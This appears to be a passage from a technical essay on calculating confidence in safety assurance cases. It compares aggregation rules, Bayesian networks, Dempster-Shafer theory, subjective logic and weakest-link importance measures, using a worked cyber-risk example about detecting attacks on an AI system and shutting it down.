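The contributions add up to 90.5%. If all the parts had equal weight, this sum would be the ordinary average of the confidence in each part. The side claim is that the parts don't overlap and that together they cover every possibility. Multiplying the sum by 99% confidence in the side claim gives an overall confidence of 89.6%.

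The 90.5% is a weighted average, like the earlier one for overall risk, so it is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system copes with whichever situation arises. The chance that it can cope with all three situations would be 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%, if the three subclaims were independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the argument logically needs every subclaim to be true, but they hold that confidence should measure how much concern the subclaims remove. This measure works well for diverse support, where either subclaim could be enough on its own. It is harder to defend for a claim that the system can handle every hazard, because failing on even one makes the claim false.

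The cyber template's top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which requires both of its branches to hold. One branch covers conventional attacks and the other covers novel attacks, which looks like a partition. Suppose a reviewer has 95% confidence in the conventional branch and 17% in the novel branch. The chance that both hold is at most 17%. If the reviewer thinks that 90% of the concern lies with conventional attacks, the weighted average is 87%, but this is not the probability that the claim is true. An author who wants to use the average should change the claim, for instance to one about the probability that the next serious attack causes unacceptable harm.

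### Cumulative support

Support is cumulative when each subclaim builds on the ones before it and all of them have to be true. With three subclaims, the rule is

confidence in parent = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the formula for two claims from the start of the section, applied twice. It doesn't assume that the subclaims are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier subclaims. If the subclaims are independent, it becomes the ordinary product rule.

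Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the cumulative case, they also assume the second subclaim has probability 0.89 if the first is true, and the third has probability 0.95 if the first two are true. For the averages, they treat each confidence as applying within a separate part.

| Rule | How the subclaims are related | Confidence in the parent claim |
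|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true; they may be related in any way | At least 0.55 |
| Product | All must be true; they are independent | 0.612 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | All must be true; each builds on the last | 0.761 |
| Simple average | They cover separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | They cover separate parts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
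| Maximum | The strongest covers everything that the others cover | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | They address the same concerns independently | 0.997 |

(The published formula for the weighted average pairs the weight of 0.3 with 0.8 and the weight of 0.2 with 0.85, which would give 0.86. The published answer of 0.865 comes from matching the weights to the confidences in their original order.)

With the same three confidences, the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on the rule. An author therefore has to justify the choice of rule as carefully as the numbers. The sum of doubts and the product are also useful as warnings, because under both rules confidence falls sharply when one subclaim is weak or when there are very many subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using them as a supplement to find places that need another look.

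### Why the product is still right for the cyber example

Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the cyber example with their new method and again arrived at the product of the confidences. Detection, revision and removal are cumulative, because the company has to complete all three after every novel attack. They don't apply in separate circumstances, and multiplying the doubts would be wrong because they are not alternative ways of taking the system offline.

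In the subclaims, the five days for revision start when the company detects the attack, and the one day for removal starts when the top-level claim becomes false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore read the 0.81 as confidence in revision given that detection has worked, and the 0.56 as confidence in removal given that both earlier steps have worked. On that reading, multiplying the numbers is exact and doesn't rely on independence. They get 21.8% because they multiply only the confidences in the three subclaims. Including the 0.8 for the side claim about delays, as their method requires, lowers the result to about 17%.

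Choosing another rule would have made the argument look far stronger. With the same confidences in the three steps and the same side claim, the simple average would give 49%, the maximum 65% and the product of doubts 77%. The 77% would make sense only if each of the three steps could take the system offline on its own.

The formula may be exact, but the numbers are right only if the experts who supplied them were estimating conditional probabilities. An expert asked about revision in isolation might say 0.81. After learning that the same team had just caught a novel attack within a day, the expert might think better of the team, say 0.95 instead, and raise the figure for removal from 0.56 to 0.75. The seven-day figure would then be 0.48 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 27%. The estimates could also fall, for example if the company had funded its excellent monitoring by cutting the budget for shutdown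 drills. Reviewers should therefore ask about the steps in order and have the experts assume each time that the earlier steps have worked. For arguments with more complex dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks, which represent the links between claims explicitly.

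## Whether calculated confidence can be trusted

Safety engineers have proposed many ways of calculating confidence in a safety case, most of them more elaborate than multiplying or averaging. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them for NASA. Where they could, they reproduced a method's own worked example and then altered it slightly to see whether the answer still made sense. Nine methods gave an implausible answer for at least one altered example. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had one that didn't suit the purpose.

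Five of the 12 methods use Bayesian networks, which can represent claims that depend on each other. Six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a closely related theory, which distinguishes disbelief in a claim from ignorance about it. The remaining method takes a weighted average.

### Bayesian networks and two-legged arguments

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether a claim is true or how a test will turn out. An arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters an observation, such as a passed test, software updates the probabilities of all the other nodes.

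Networks are useful for multi-legged arguments, which support one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence. Littlewood and Wright used a network to study how much confidence a second leg adds, and found that supportive evidence can lower confidence. A small network with invented numbers reproduces this counterintuitive result.

Suppose an outside firm tests some software and then reviews its code. Before seeing any results, a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the software is correct and a 20% chance that the firm is careless. A careless firm always reports no problems, even if the software is incorrect. A careful firm's tests pass all correct software and 10% of incorrect software. Its code reviews usually find something to criticize, so only 30% of correct software and 10% of incorrect software get a clean review.

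| What the firm reports | Chance that the software is correct | Chance that the firm is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% |
| Passed tests only | 78% | 31% |
| Clean review only | 61% | 56% |
| Passed tests and a clean review | 68% | 62% |

Passed tests alone raise confidence in the software, and so does a clean review alone. But after the tests have passed, a clean review by the same firm lowers confidence from 78% to 68%, because it suggests that the firm is careless, and a careless firm's tests are worthless. If a different firm, with its own 20% chance of being careless, had done the review, confidence would have risen to 85%.

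An argument diagram would show the tests and the review as two supports for one claim, but not that the same firm did both. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore object to generating a Bayesian network automatically from the diagram. The result has the complexity of a Bayesian network but lacks its main advantage, which is showing dependencies, because somebody who knows the case has to add those by hand. The probability tables are also laborious to fill in. A claim that depends on ten others, each true or false, needs a table with 1,024 rows, so many methods use standard formulas or patterns instead.

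### Keeping disbelief apart from ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that strong evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting people leave some of their belief uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of someone who assigns 0.2 to an indicator light being on, 0.5 to its being off, and the uncommitted 0.3 to "on or off". The belief that the light is on is 0.2, and its plausibility is one minus the belief that the light is off, or 0.5.

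Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. Take an example that Graydon and Holloway reproduced, in which a developer supports a claim with an analysis of possible faults and with tests:

| Source | For the claim | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

The rule multiplies each entry for one source by each entry for the other. The products in which one source favors the claim and the other opposes it add up to (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.5), or 0.19. The rule discards these and scales the remaining 0.81 up to 1. This is strange in a safety case, where a conflict between two sources is a reason to investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critics have questioned the rule and researchers have proposed many replacements.

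Guiochet and colleagues go further and assume that evidence in a safety case never counts against a claim. They set disbelief to zero, which leaves only confidence and uncertainty. This removes much of the reason for using the theory.

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, expresses a view of a claim as an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An opinion also has a base rate, the probability someone would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

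belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Suppose the company in the cyber example runs its shutdown drill eight times and succeeds every time. Its opinion that the next drill will succeed is (0.8, 0, 0.2). Adding the base rate's share of the uncertainty to the belief gives a probability of 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.9. A company with 89 successes and nine failures would have the opinion (0.89, 0.09, 0.02), which also gives 0.9. The probability alone doesn't show that the first company needs more drills, while the second needs to find out why nine of its drills failed.

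### Two recent uses of subjective logic

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend this to a whole argument. They assign an opinion to every claim, assumption and item of evidence. They assign two more to each link, one for how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and another for how far to believe it if the premise is false. They use different operations for subclaims that must all be true, subclaims where one is enough, and several sources of evidence for the same claim.

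In their example, the three items of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the opinion on the top-level claim is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). Perfect evidence would raise the belief in that claim from 0.74 to only 0.86, because they assume a little uncertainty in every link. A reviewer can therefore see how much doubt comes from the reasoning rather than the evidence.

Herd and colleagues undo part of this benefit by assuming that if a premise is false, the conclusion is certainly false too, which they call conservative. But a system can be safe even when one argument for its safety fails. Without other information, a false premise should lead to full uncertainty about the conclusion, (0, 0, 1) in this notation, rather than full disbelief, (0, 1, 0). Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that their operations for combining claims assume independent evidence, and that this assumption often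 fails in practice, for example when several measurements use the same dataset.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update an opinion while a system runs. Their example is software that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an opinion of about (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). They then add some uncertainty because the test data may be poor.

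With that many observations, simply adding new results to the count would change the opinion very slowly. Ten further failures would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.952. The researchers want an immediate warning, so their method also moves belief to disbelief as soon as failures appear. In simulated driving, belief dropped after failures and recovered slowly.

This makes the figure more useful as an alarm, but the figure is no longer the probability that Bayes's rule would give. The method also depends on knowing how many cones the software missed. That number is available in a simulator but not on a real road, and a company similarly doesn't know how many novel attacks its monitoring has missed.

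### How the calculations go wrong

One of the 12 methods that Graydon and Holloway examined averages the support for claims about separate hazards. They extended its example to 21 hazards and supposed that the developer had a formal proof that 20 of them could not occur. They then supposed that the proof for one hazard was irrelevant because someone had entered the wrong premises into the proof software. Support for the claim about that hazard fell from 0.80 to 0.05, but support for the claim that the developer had dealt with every hazard fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. Six of the 12 methods could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way.

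An average also depends on how the author divides the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this objection with two subclaims at 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived because if a developer splits one set of tests into ten, each part contains fewer tests and deserves less confidence. That is a fair answer for tests, but if a developer has a separate proof for each hazard, listing the hazards separately doesn't reduce confidence in any of the proofs. A better remedy is to divide the original subclaim's weight among the ten new ones, which keeps the average at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway found that the published methods gave little help with choosing weights, and that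 the examples with weighted hazards all gave them equal weight.

Graydon and Holloway's demonstration of this problem seems to contain an arithmetic error. They merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one and reported that support for the main claim fell from 0.765 to 0.079, low enough to reject the argument. They appear to have divided the total by 21, although only three hazards remained. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is probably still high enough to accept the argument. The result still depends too much on how the author counts hazards, but the drop is much smaller than they reported.

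In another example, a safety argument depends on a complete list of hazards. The original method, a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, started with 85% confidence in the list and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gave 90.0%. Cutting it to 0.1% still gave 86.4%, so someone who was almost sure that the list was incomplete would remain confident in the system. This happens because the network's table makes the premises at least 80% likely to be adequate even if the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues called the table's values "very arbitrary".

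A method by Cyra and Górski has the opposite fault. Under one of its rules, confidence falls roughly as if the assessor had multiplied together the confidence in each subclaim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument about 20 hazards in which the assessor was certain about four, had very high confidence about 13 and had high confidence about three. The method gave very low confidence in the system's safety. It gave the same result when the assessor was certain about 19 hazards and had almost no support for the claim about the other, so a regulator who used that result to reject the second system would have to reject the first one too.

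Leaving out a dependence can do even more damage. One project recommended a network in which separate nodes for failure frequency and severity feed into a node for safety. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities, paired differently. The worst failure is among the rarest in one system and the most common in the other, which makes the second system's expected harm about a million times greater. The network gives both systems the same result because it does not represent which severity belongs to which frequency.

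### Checking the argument before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such arguments should never reach the calculation, because Assurance 2.0 has reviewers check soundness first. Reviewers would reject a subclaim with almost no support, or a hazard list with a 0.1% chance of being complete. Bloomfield and Rushby think other methods go wrong by trying to judge soundness, objections and strength in one calculation.

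Their method also handles the less extreme versions of the hazard-list example better. It multiplies confidence in the subclaims, which is 90% here, by confidence in the list. The result is 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% if it is 85%. Zhao and colleagues' network gave nearly the same result for both cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Reviewers catch the weak subclaim when they make a yes-or-no judgement about it, and the calculation adds nothing. Whether they catch it depends on how sure they must be before they accept a subclaim as true.

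An argument might have 20 equally weighted subclaims, 19 of them at 95% confidence, and reviewers might accept any subclaim at 80% or above. If the last subclaim is at 79%, they send the argument back without calculating an average. If it is at 81%, they continue and calculate an average of 94.3%. The average would have been 94.2% in the first case, so readers can't tell from the average that one argument only just passed and the other failed. Bloomfield and Rushby do not show in their reply that 80% is a better threshold than 60% or 95%, or that different reviewers would put the same subclaim on the same side of it.

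The cyber example would probably fail the check. After allowing for its side claim, confidence in the detection claim is only 48%, and few reviewers would accept that claim as true. Under the strict procedure, nobody would calculate the 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, although that figure quickly shows a manager how weak the argument is.

Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence figures mainly for comparing arguments, deciding where to focus effort and finding claims that reviewers accepted with less certainty. Rough figures may be good enough for these purposes, but better arguments must still get higher figures reasonably often, and only testing can establish whether they do.

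### How much testing the methods have had

Most proposals that Graydon and Holloway reviewed came with a worked example and no further test. A plausible result on one example is weak evidence that a method works, since the inventor chose both the example and the settings. Graydon and Holloway knew of only two empirical studies, and neither measured whether a method could distinguish a good safety case from a bad one.

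In one of them, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess simple arguments. The students' answers differed from the method's results by between about two-thirds of a step and slightly more than one step on its verbal scales. When the students assessed the same conclusions twice, their own two answers differed by about as much. But Cyra and Górski had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters, which makes close agreement less impressive. The students might also have judged the arguments badly, and a method that matched them would then be wrong too.

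The other study surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation about a method. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts may have wanted to please the presenter, and they had no data on the method's accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway showed how this method could fail. It rates a list of hazards partly on whether someone independent checked it, whether there are records of who took part, and whether there is information about their competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could meet all three criteria by checking each other's work, because the record of their incompetence counts as information about their competence. The method could then give their list a very high rating.

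### What practitioners use instead

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments, in industries such as cars, defense, rail and nuclear power. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion because they had never heard of such methods, and three gave unclear answers.

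Some participants doubted that methods for calculating confidence worked, or that a few numbers could capture what a safety case contains. Others did not know how to choose the inputs or defend the result to a regulator. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", since people might trust it and stop looking for better evidence.

Another objection was the amount of work. Diemert and colleagues describe a Dempster-Shafer method that needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A safety case with 500 parts would therefore need at least 1,500 numbers, and someone would have to justify each one.

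Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on far too optimistic numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

All 19 participants used review, in which colleagues or independent experts read the safety case and question it. Twelve used defeaters and nine used checklists. Five described a stricter kind of review that examines each step of the argument in turn. One participant's company had already produced several safety cases when it first searched systematically for doubts, and it found about 25 problems it had missed. It could fix some immediately, but about 12 were harder.

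These methods have had little validation either. One participant thought people relied too heavily on peer review, and others did not know when to stop looking for defeaters. The interviews show what practitioners prefer, and those preferences may partly reflect what they already know how to do.

The sample also limits the study's conclusions. Diemert and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, and 13 of the 19 participants were in North America. They acknowledge that they can't generalize statistically to everyone who works on safety cases. The industries they list don't include frontier AI, where developers have less experience with safety cases and fewer established standards to check against.

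Only two participants had used a quantitative method on a real system. One was the only participant with a positive opinion, and the other's opinion was unclear. Eleven of the 13 critics knew about the methods but had never used them on a real system. These critics may have had good reasons to avoid the methods, but their opinions are no better a measure of accuracy than those of the 13 experts who liked the method in the earlier survey.

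### What a useful test would measure

Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments and large case studies. Graydon and Holloway suggest measuring three things: whether people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different but equally good arguments about the same system get similar results, and whether systems with high calculated confidence have fewer accidents. The first is not enough on its own, since a method that always gave "medium" would be perfectly consistent. The last is the hardest to check because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

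Researchers could test calculated confidence without waiting for accidents by planting flaws in safety cases. They could remove an essential side claim from some cases and replace relevant evidence with irrelevant evidence in others. One group of reviewers would calculate confidence, and another would spend the same amount of time on ordinary review. If the calculated figures were no lower for the flawed cases, or if the ordinary reviewers found more of the flaws, a developer would have little reason to collect 1,500 numbers for the calculation.

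## What makes one part of an argument the weakest

A team that wants to strengthen the cyber example has seven doubtful parts to choose from. Advice to "fix the weakest link" doesn't settle the choice, because the phrase can mean any of these:

- the part that reviewers believe least
- the part whose improvement would raise confidence in the conclusion most
- the part that would damage the conclusion most if it were false
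- the part most worth investigating for the effort it takes

The detection subclaim has the lowest confidence, at 0.6. Making it certain would also help the most, raising confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.29. But under the product rule, any of the seven parts would reduce that confidence to zero if it were false. And the shutdown drill may still be the best use of the team's effort.

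### Pollock's principle

*Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1786 that the evidence for a conclusion "can be no greater than that of the weakest link". John Pollock defends a stronger rule in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001). Under this rule, if nothing counts against an argument, the support it gives its conclusion equals the lowest figure given to any of its premises or the reasons that connect them. In the cyber example, this gives 0.6 instead of 0.17.

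Pollock objects to multiplying mainly because it would stop people from reasoning with many premises at once. A hundred independent premises at 0.99 have a product of only 0.37, yet an engineer will readily use a hundred measurements to calculate the size of a bridge girder. Pollock argues that if a valid deduction from justified beliefs always produces another justified belief, adding premises cannot reduce the support for the conclusion.

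The engineer example is less convincing than it seems because girders have safety margins, so the bridge will stand even if a few measurements are slightly off. If a single wrong measurement would bring it down, the 63% chance of at least one error ought to stop construction. Pollock's rule would also give a safety case with 10,000 independent claims, each at 99% confidence, the same 99% as a case with one such claim.

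However, Pollock does not treat degrees of justification as probabilities. In his later paper *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, a belief counts as justified once its support passes a threshold that depends on the context. Under the weakest link principle, if every premise passes the threshold, the conclusion does too. This suits the soundness check in Assurance 2.0, where reviewers do something similar. Estimating how likely the conclusion is to be wrong requires probabilities, and the lowest premise probability is only an upper limit on the probability that the conclusion is true.

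As worded, Reid's claim is only this limit. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) formally separates the limit from the idea that a conclusion is exactly as strong as its weakest premise. Multiplying the strengths of the premises satisfies the limit, but the product need not equal the strength of the weakest one. The philosopher Douglas Walton gives a practical reason for the limit: a critic always attacks the weakest premise, and so has no reason to find the conclusion more plausible than that premise.

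The choice of rule also changes where a team should work. Under the product rule, any improvement raises the result. Under Pollock's rule, a perfect shutdown drill would not raise it, and perfect detection would raise it only from 0.6 to 0.7, because the drill's side claim would then be the lowest figure.

Pardo and colleagues also describe a rival view, the last link principle, on which an argument is as strong as its last step. Suppose a library has a weak rule that snoring is misbehavior, a strong rule that people who misbehave lose access, and a moderately strong rule that professors have access. A snoring professor has access under the weakest link principle but not under the last link principle. Some researchers think the last link principle fits legal reasoning. It would be a poor guide to safety, because anyone applying it would judge the seven-day claim by the step that adds up the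 days and ignore the evidence for detection.

### Measuring how much a part matters

Reliability engineers have a general way to measure the importance of one component in a system. Z. W. Birnbaum proposed it in 1969, and Rausand explains it in *Component Importance*. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes, while everything else stays the same. In an argument, the parts take the place of components, and confidence in the conclusion takes the place of reliability:

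importance = confidence if the part is true − confidence if the part is false

The measure does not depend on how likely the part itself is to be true. To find how much the team would gain by making a part certain, which Rausand calls its improvement potential, multiply by the remaining doubt:

gain from certainty = importance × doubt in the part

For the cyber example under the product rule, the results are:

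| Part | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Gain from certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection subclaim | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Detection side claim | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Revision subclaim | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Revision side claim | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Removal subclaim | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Removal side claim | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Joining side claim | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

When an argument needs every part, as here, the least believed part always ranks first on both measures. Vatn (2021), in the lecture summary *TPK4120*, connects this result to the saying that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. Detection stays at the top of the ranking unless its 0.6 is too low by more than 0.1, so the team doesn't need precise figures to use the ranking.

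Certainty is rarely achievable, so Rausand also describes a "credible" improvement potential, based on the best level a component could realistically reach. For example, better monitoring might raise the detection subclaim only to 0.65, while a realistic drill might raise the removal side claim from 0.7 to 0.9. Confidence in the seven-day claim would rise to 19% with the monitoring and 22% with the drill, so the drill would be the better project, even though detection is the least believed and most important part.

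Neither improvement would rescue the argument. If the seven parts are independent and at least one fails, there is a 48% chance that the detection subclaim is among the failures but only a 14% chance that it is the only one. Engineers call these measures Fussell-Vesely importance and criticality importance, respectively, and use them to work out which component probably caused a breakdown. The argument has several weak links. In more than half of the cases where it fails, two or more parts have failed, so a team that repairs one will usually find another still broken.

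### When a false part would not be fatal

*Importance Measures* (2025), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes components whose failure contributes a lot to the overall risk from those that do a lot to prevent an accident. A component can be important in the second way even if it rarely fails. One measure of this second kind of importance, risk achievement worth, compares the chance of system failure when a component has failed with the ordinary chance. It cannot rank the parts of the cyber example, because under the product rule the failure of any one part would raise the chance of overall failure from 83% to 100%.

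The parts differ once the calculation allows for a conclusion being true even when the argument for it fails. If a shutdown has a 50% chance of succeeding even when the drill was unrepresentative, as in the earlier illustration, confidence in the seven-day claim is 25% when the drill was representative and 16% when it was not, so the importance of the side claim about the drill falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Making that side claim certain would now add about 3 percentage points to confidence in the seven-day claim. Making certain the side claim that the steps follow without delay would add 5.5, even though reviewers already have more confidence in it.

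Birnbaum's definition also assumes that components are independent. Engineers sometimes compare the system with and without a component even when failures have a common cause, but they can easily choose the wrong thing to compare. If one incident team handles detection, revision and removal, the team may be the weakest link, even though the diagram has no box for it. Better staffing that raised confidence in all three subclaims by only 0.05 would increase overall confidence from 17% to 21%, while a drill that raised confidence in the removal side claim by 0.1 would increase it to 20%.

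### Where the least believed part matters less

In the partitioned argument about two hazards, the least believed part is the one that covers everything else, at 80%. But it covers only a tenth of the concern:

| Part | Share of the concern | Confidence within the part | Doubt it adds, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 6.0 |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 1.5 |
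| Everything else | 10% | 80% | 2.0 |

Hazard 1 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the doubt. Removing all doubt about it would raise overall confidence from 89.6% to 95.5%, while doing the same for "everything else" would raise it only to 91.6%. These figures include the 99% confidence in the side claim that the three parts are separate and complete. That side claim has the highest Birnbaum importance, 0.905, because overall confidence drops to zero if it is false. Removing the remaining doubt about it would add only 0.9 percentage points, the smallest gain, because reviewers are already nearly sure of it. A reviewer should still check it carefully, since a mistake there would reduce overall confidence more than a mistake anywhere else.

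The ranking depends on what the conclusion claims. If it claimed that the system copes with all three situations, the least believed subclaim would rank first. Confidence in that conclusion would be 68%, assuming the subclaims are independent. Making the least believed subclaim certain would raise this to 86%, while doing the same for hazard 1 would raise it to 76%.

When either of two independent subclaims could establish the conclusion, the stronger one has the higher Birnbaum importance. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the combined confidence is 99.5%. One more percentage point for testing raises it to 99.6%, while one more for static analysis raises it to 99.55%. Vatn therefore advises engineers to improve the best component of a system with backups. But the last few points are usually the hardest to gain, and halving the doubt in either subclaim has the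 same effect on the result, so engineers should normally choose whichever doubt is cheaper to reduce.

The side claim that the two subclaims are independent often limits confidence in such an argument more than either subclaim does. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 90% confidence in that side claim limits overall confidence to 89.5%. Perfect testing would raise this only to 90%, while certainty about independence would raise it to 99.5%.

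Their rule exaggerates the effect of mere overlap, but even without the rule, doubt about the side claim comes to account for most of the total doubt as the evidence improves. Suppose each method gives 99% confidence, and there is a 10% chance that the second adds nothing to the first. The total doubt is then about 0.109%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from that 10% chance. A developer with two strong methods should therefore look for reasons they might fail together before refining either one.

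In an example from Pollock, two people report that a president has been assassinated. The second report adds support if people in their community speak independently, but reduces it if they tend to confirm each other's statements only when the statements are made up. Pollock concludes that no fixed formula can combine two reasons, and that we need to know how often such pairs of reports are true.

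### Ranking doubts by the effort they take

Barrett and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. Any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument, for instance by challenging a reasoning step, comes before all the others. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system if investigation confirmed them. Such changes could make work on other parts useless, so it pays to find out about them early. The team then scores whatever is left:

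score = (probability of confirmation + impact) / effort

Impact is the increase in confidence in the conclusion if the team refutes the defeater. Effort is a relative judgement between 0 and 1. Each of the three quantities can have a weight, which Barrett and colleagues set to 1 in their example.

They compare two defeaters from the cyber example. One is the historical evidence that novel attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks, and the other is evidence that managers under pressure have not followed the shutdown protocol. Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting the doubt about detection would raise the detection subclaim from 0.6 to 0.85, and that refuting the doubt about shutdown would raise the removal subclaim from 0.8 to 0.9. (They describe the shutdown doubt as an attack on the side claim but change the figure for the subclaim. Raising the side claim by 0.1 instead would make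 little difference.)

| | Doubt about detection | Doubt about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of confirmation | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact of refuting it | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

Detection therefore comes first. All the inputs are hypothetical, and the impacts are slightly too high because Barrett and colleagues subtracted rounded figures. Without that rounding, the impacts are 0.073 and 0.022.

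The impacts hardly affect the scores, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 without them. No single part of the fragment can have an impact above 0.12, while probabilities can reach 1, so a harmless defeater can easily outrank an important one. If two defeaters take equal effort, one with a 0.9 probability of confirmation and no impact ranks above one with a 0.75 probability and the maximum impact. Barrett and colleagues notice that impacts are much smaller than probabilities and recommend testing how the ranking changes with the weights.

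Changing the weight on effort never changes the order of the scores, because the weight divides every score by the same amount. They suggest that a team short of resources might care more about effort. Such a team could square the effort term instead.

A more basic problem is that the score adds the probability of *confirming* a doubt to the gain from *refuting* it. The team gets that gain only if the doubt turns out to be wrong, so the gain becomes less likely as the probability of confirmation rises. The two quantities serve different aims, and each aim has a simpler formula.

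A team that wants to find out quickly whether the argument fails should divide each doubt's probability of being confirmed by the effort of checking it, and start with the highest result. Detection comes first, at 1.25, and shutdown second, at 0.81. If the two doubts are independent and the team stops as soon as it confirms one, starting with detection takes 0.80 units of effort on average, compared with 1.01 for starting with shutdown.

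A team that wants to raise confidence should use the expected gain:

expected gain per unit of effort = (1 − probability of confirmation) × impact / effort

With the unrounded impacts, this gives an expected gain of about 0.030 for detection and 0.010 for shutdown. Detection still ranks first, but the two measures can disagree. If the probability of confirming the doubt about detection were 0.95, detection's score under Barrett and colleagues' formula would rise to about 1.7, but its expected gain would fall to 0.006, below that of shutdown. A probability that high is quite plausible, because past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks.

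Even the expected gain leaves out the loss of confidence if the team confirms the doubt. If the original 0.6 already allows for a 75% chance that the doubt about detection is right, refuting the doubt would raise confidence in the subclaim to 0.85, and confirming it would lower confidence to about 0.52. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.6, so an investigation doesn't raise confidence on average. It is worth doing because the team might act differently afterwards, for example by repairing the system or cancelling a release.

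None of the scores covers whether to investigate at all. For the shutdown doubt, Barrett and colleagues mention a possible repair, an independent authority to oversee shutdown decisions. A team that investigates first pays for the investigation and, if it confirms the doubt, for the repair as well. With a 65% chance of confirming the doubt, going straight to the repair is cheaper on average if the repair costs less than about 2.9 times as much as the investigation. The limit rises to four times with a 75% chance.

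Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes defeaters are independent. One test might settle two doubts, or a redesign that answers one doubt might make another irrelevant. The score also measures impact on confidence, not harm, so a doubt about a small loss can score as high as a doubt about a catastrophe. Gohar and colleagues' defeater cards would help with this second problem because they record how severe and likely each problem is and why the team gave it its priority.

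### The part that is missing

All these measures work by changing the figure for some part of the argument, so they cannot reveal a missing part. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives the simple example of a father judging a safety case for the claim that "Tim is a safe driver". The case gives evidence of Tim's ability to drive but none about the condition of his car, so the father could vary every number in the argument without learning that the brakes might not work.

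The seven-day fragment also omits cases where taking the system offline wouldn't stop an attack because the attackers no longer need the system. They might have stolen a copy of the model, or already have working malware that spreads by itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises a similar problem in its example of a robotics company that uses an AI agent to write product code. One challenge to the claim about taking the agent down concerns code in products the company has already shipped.

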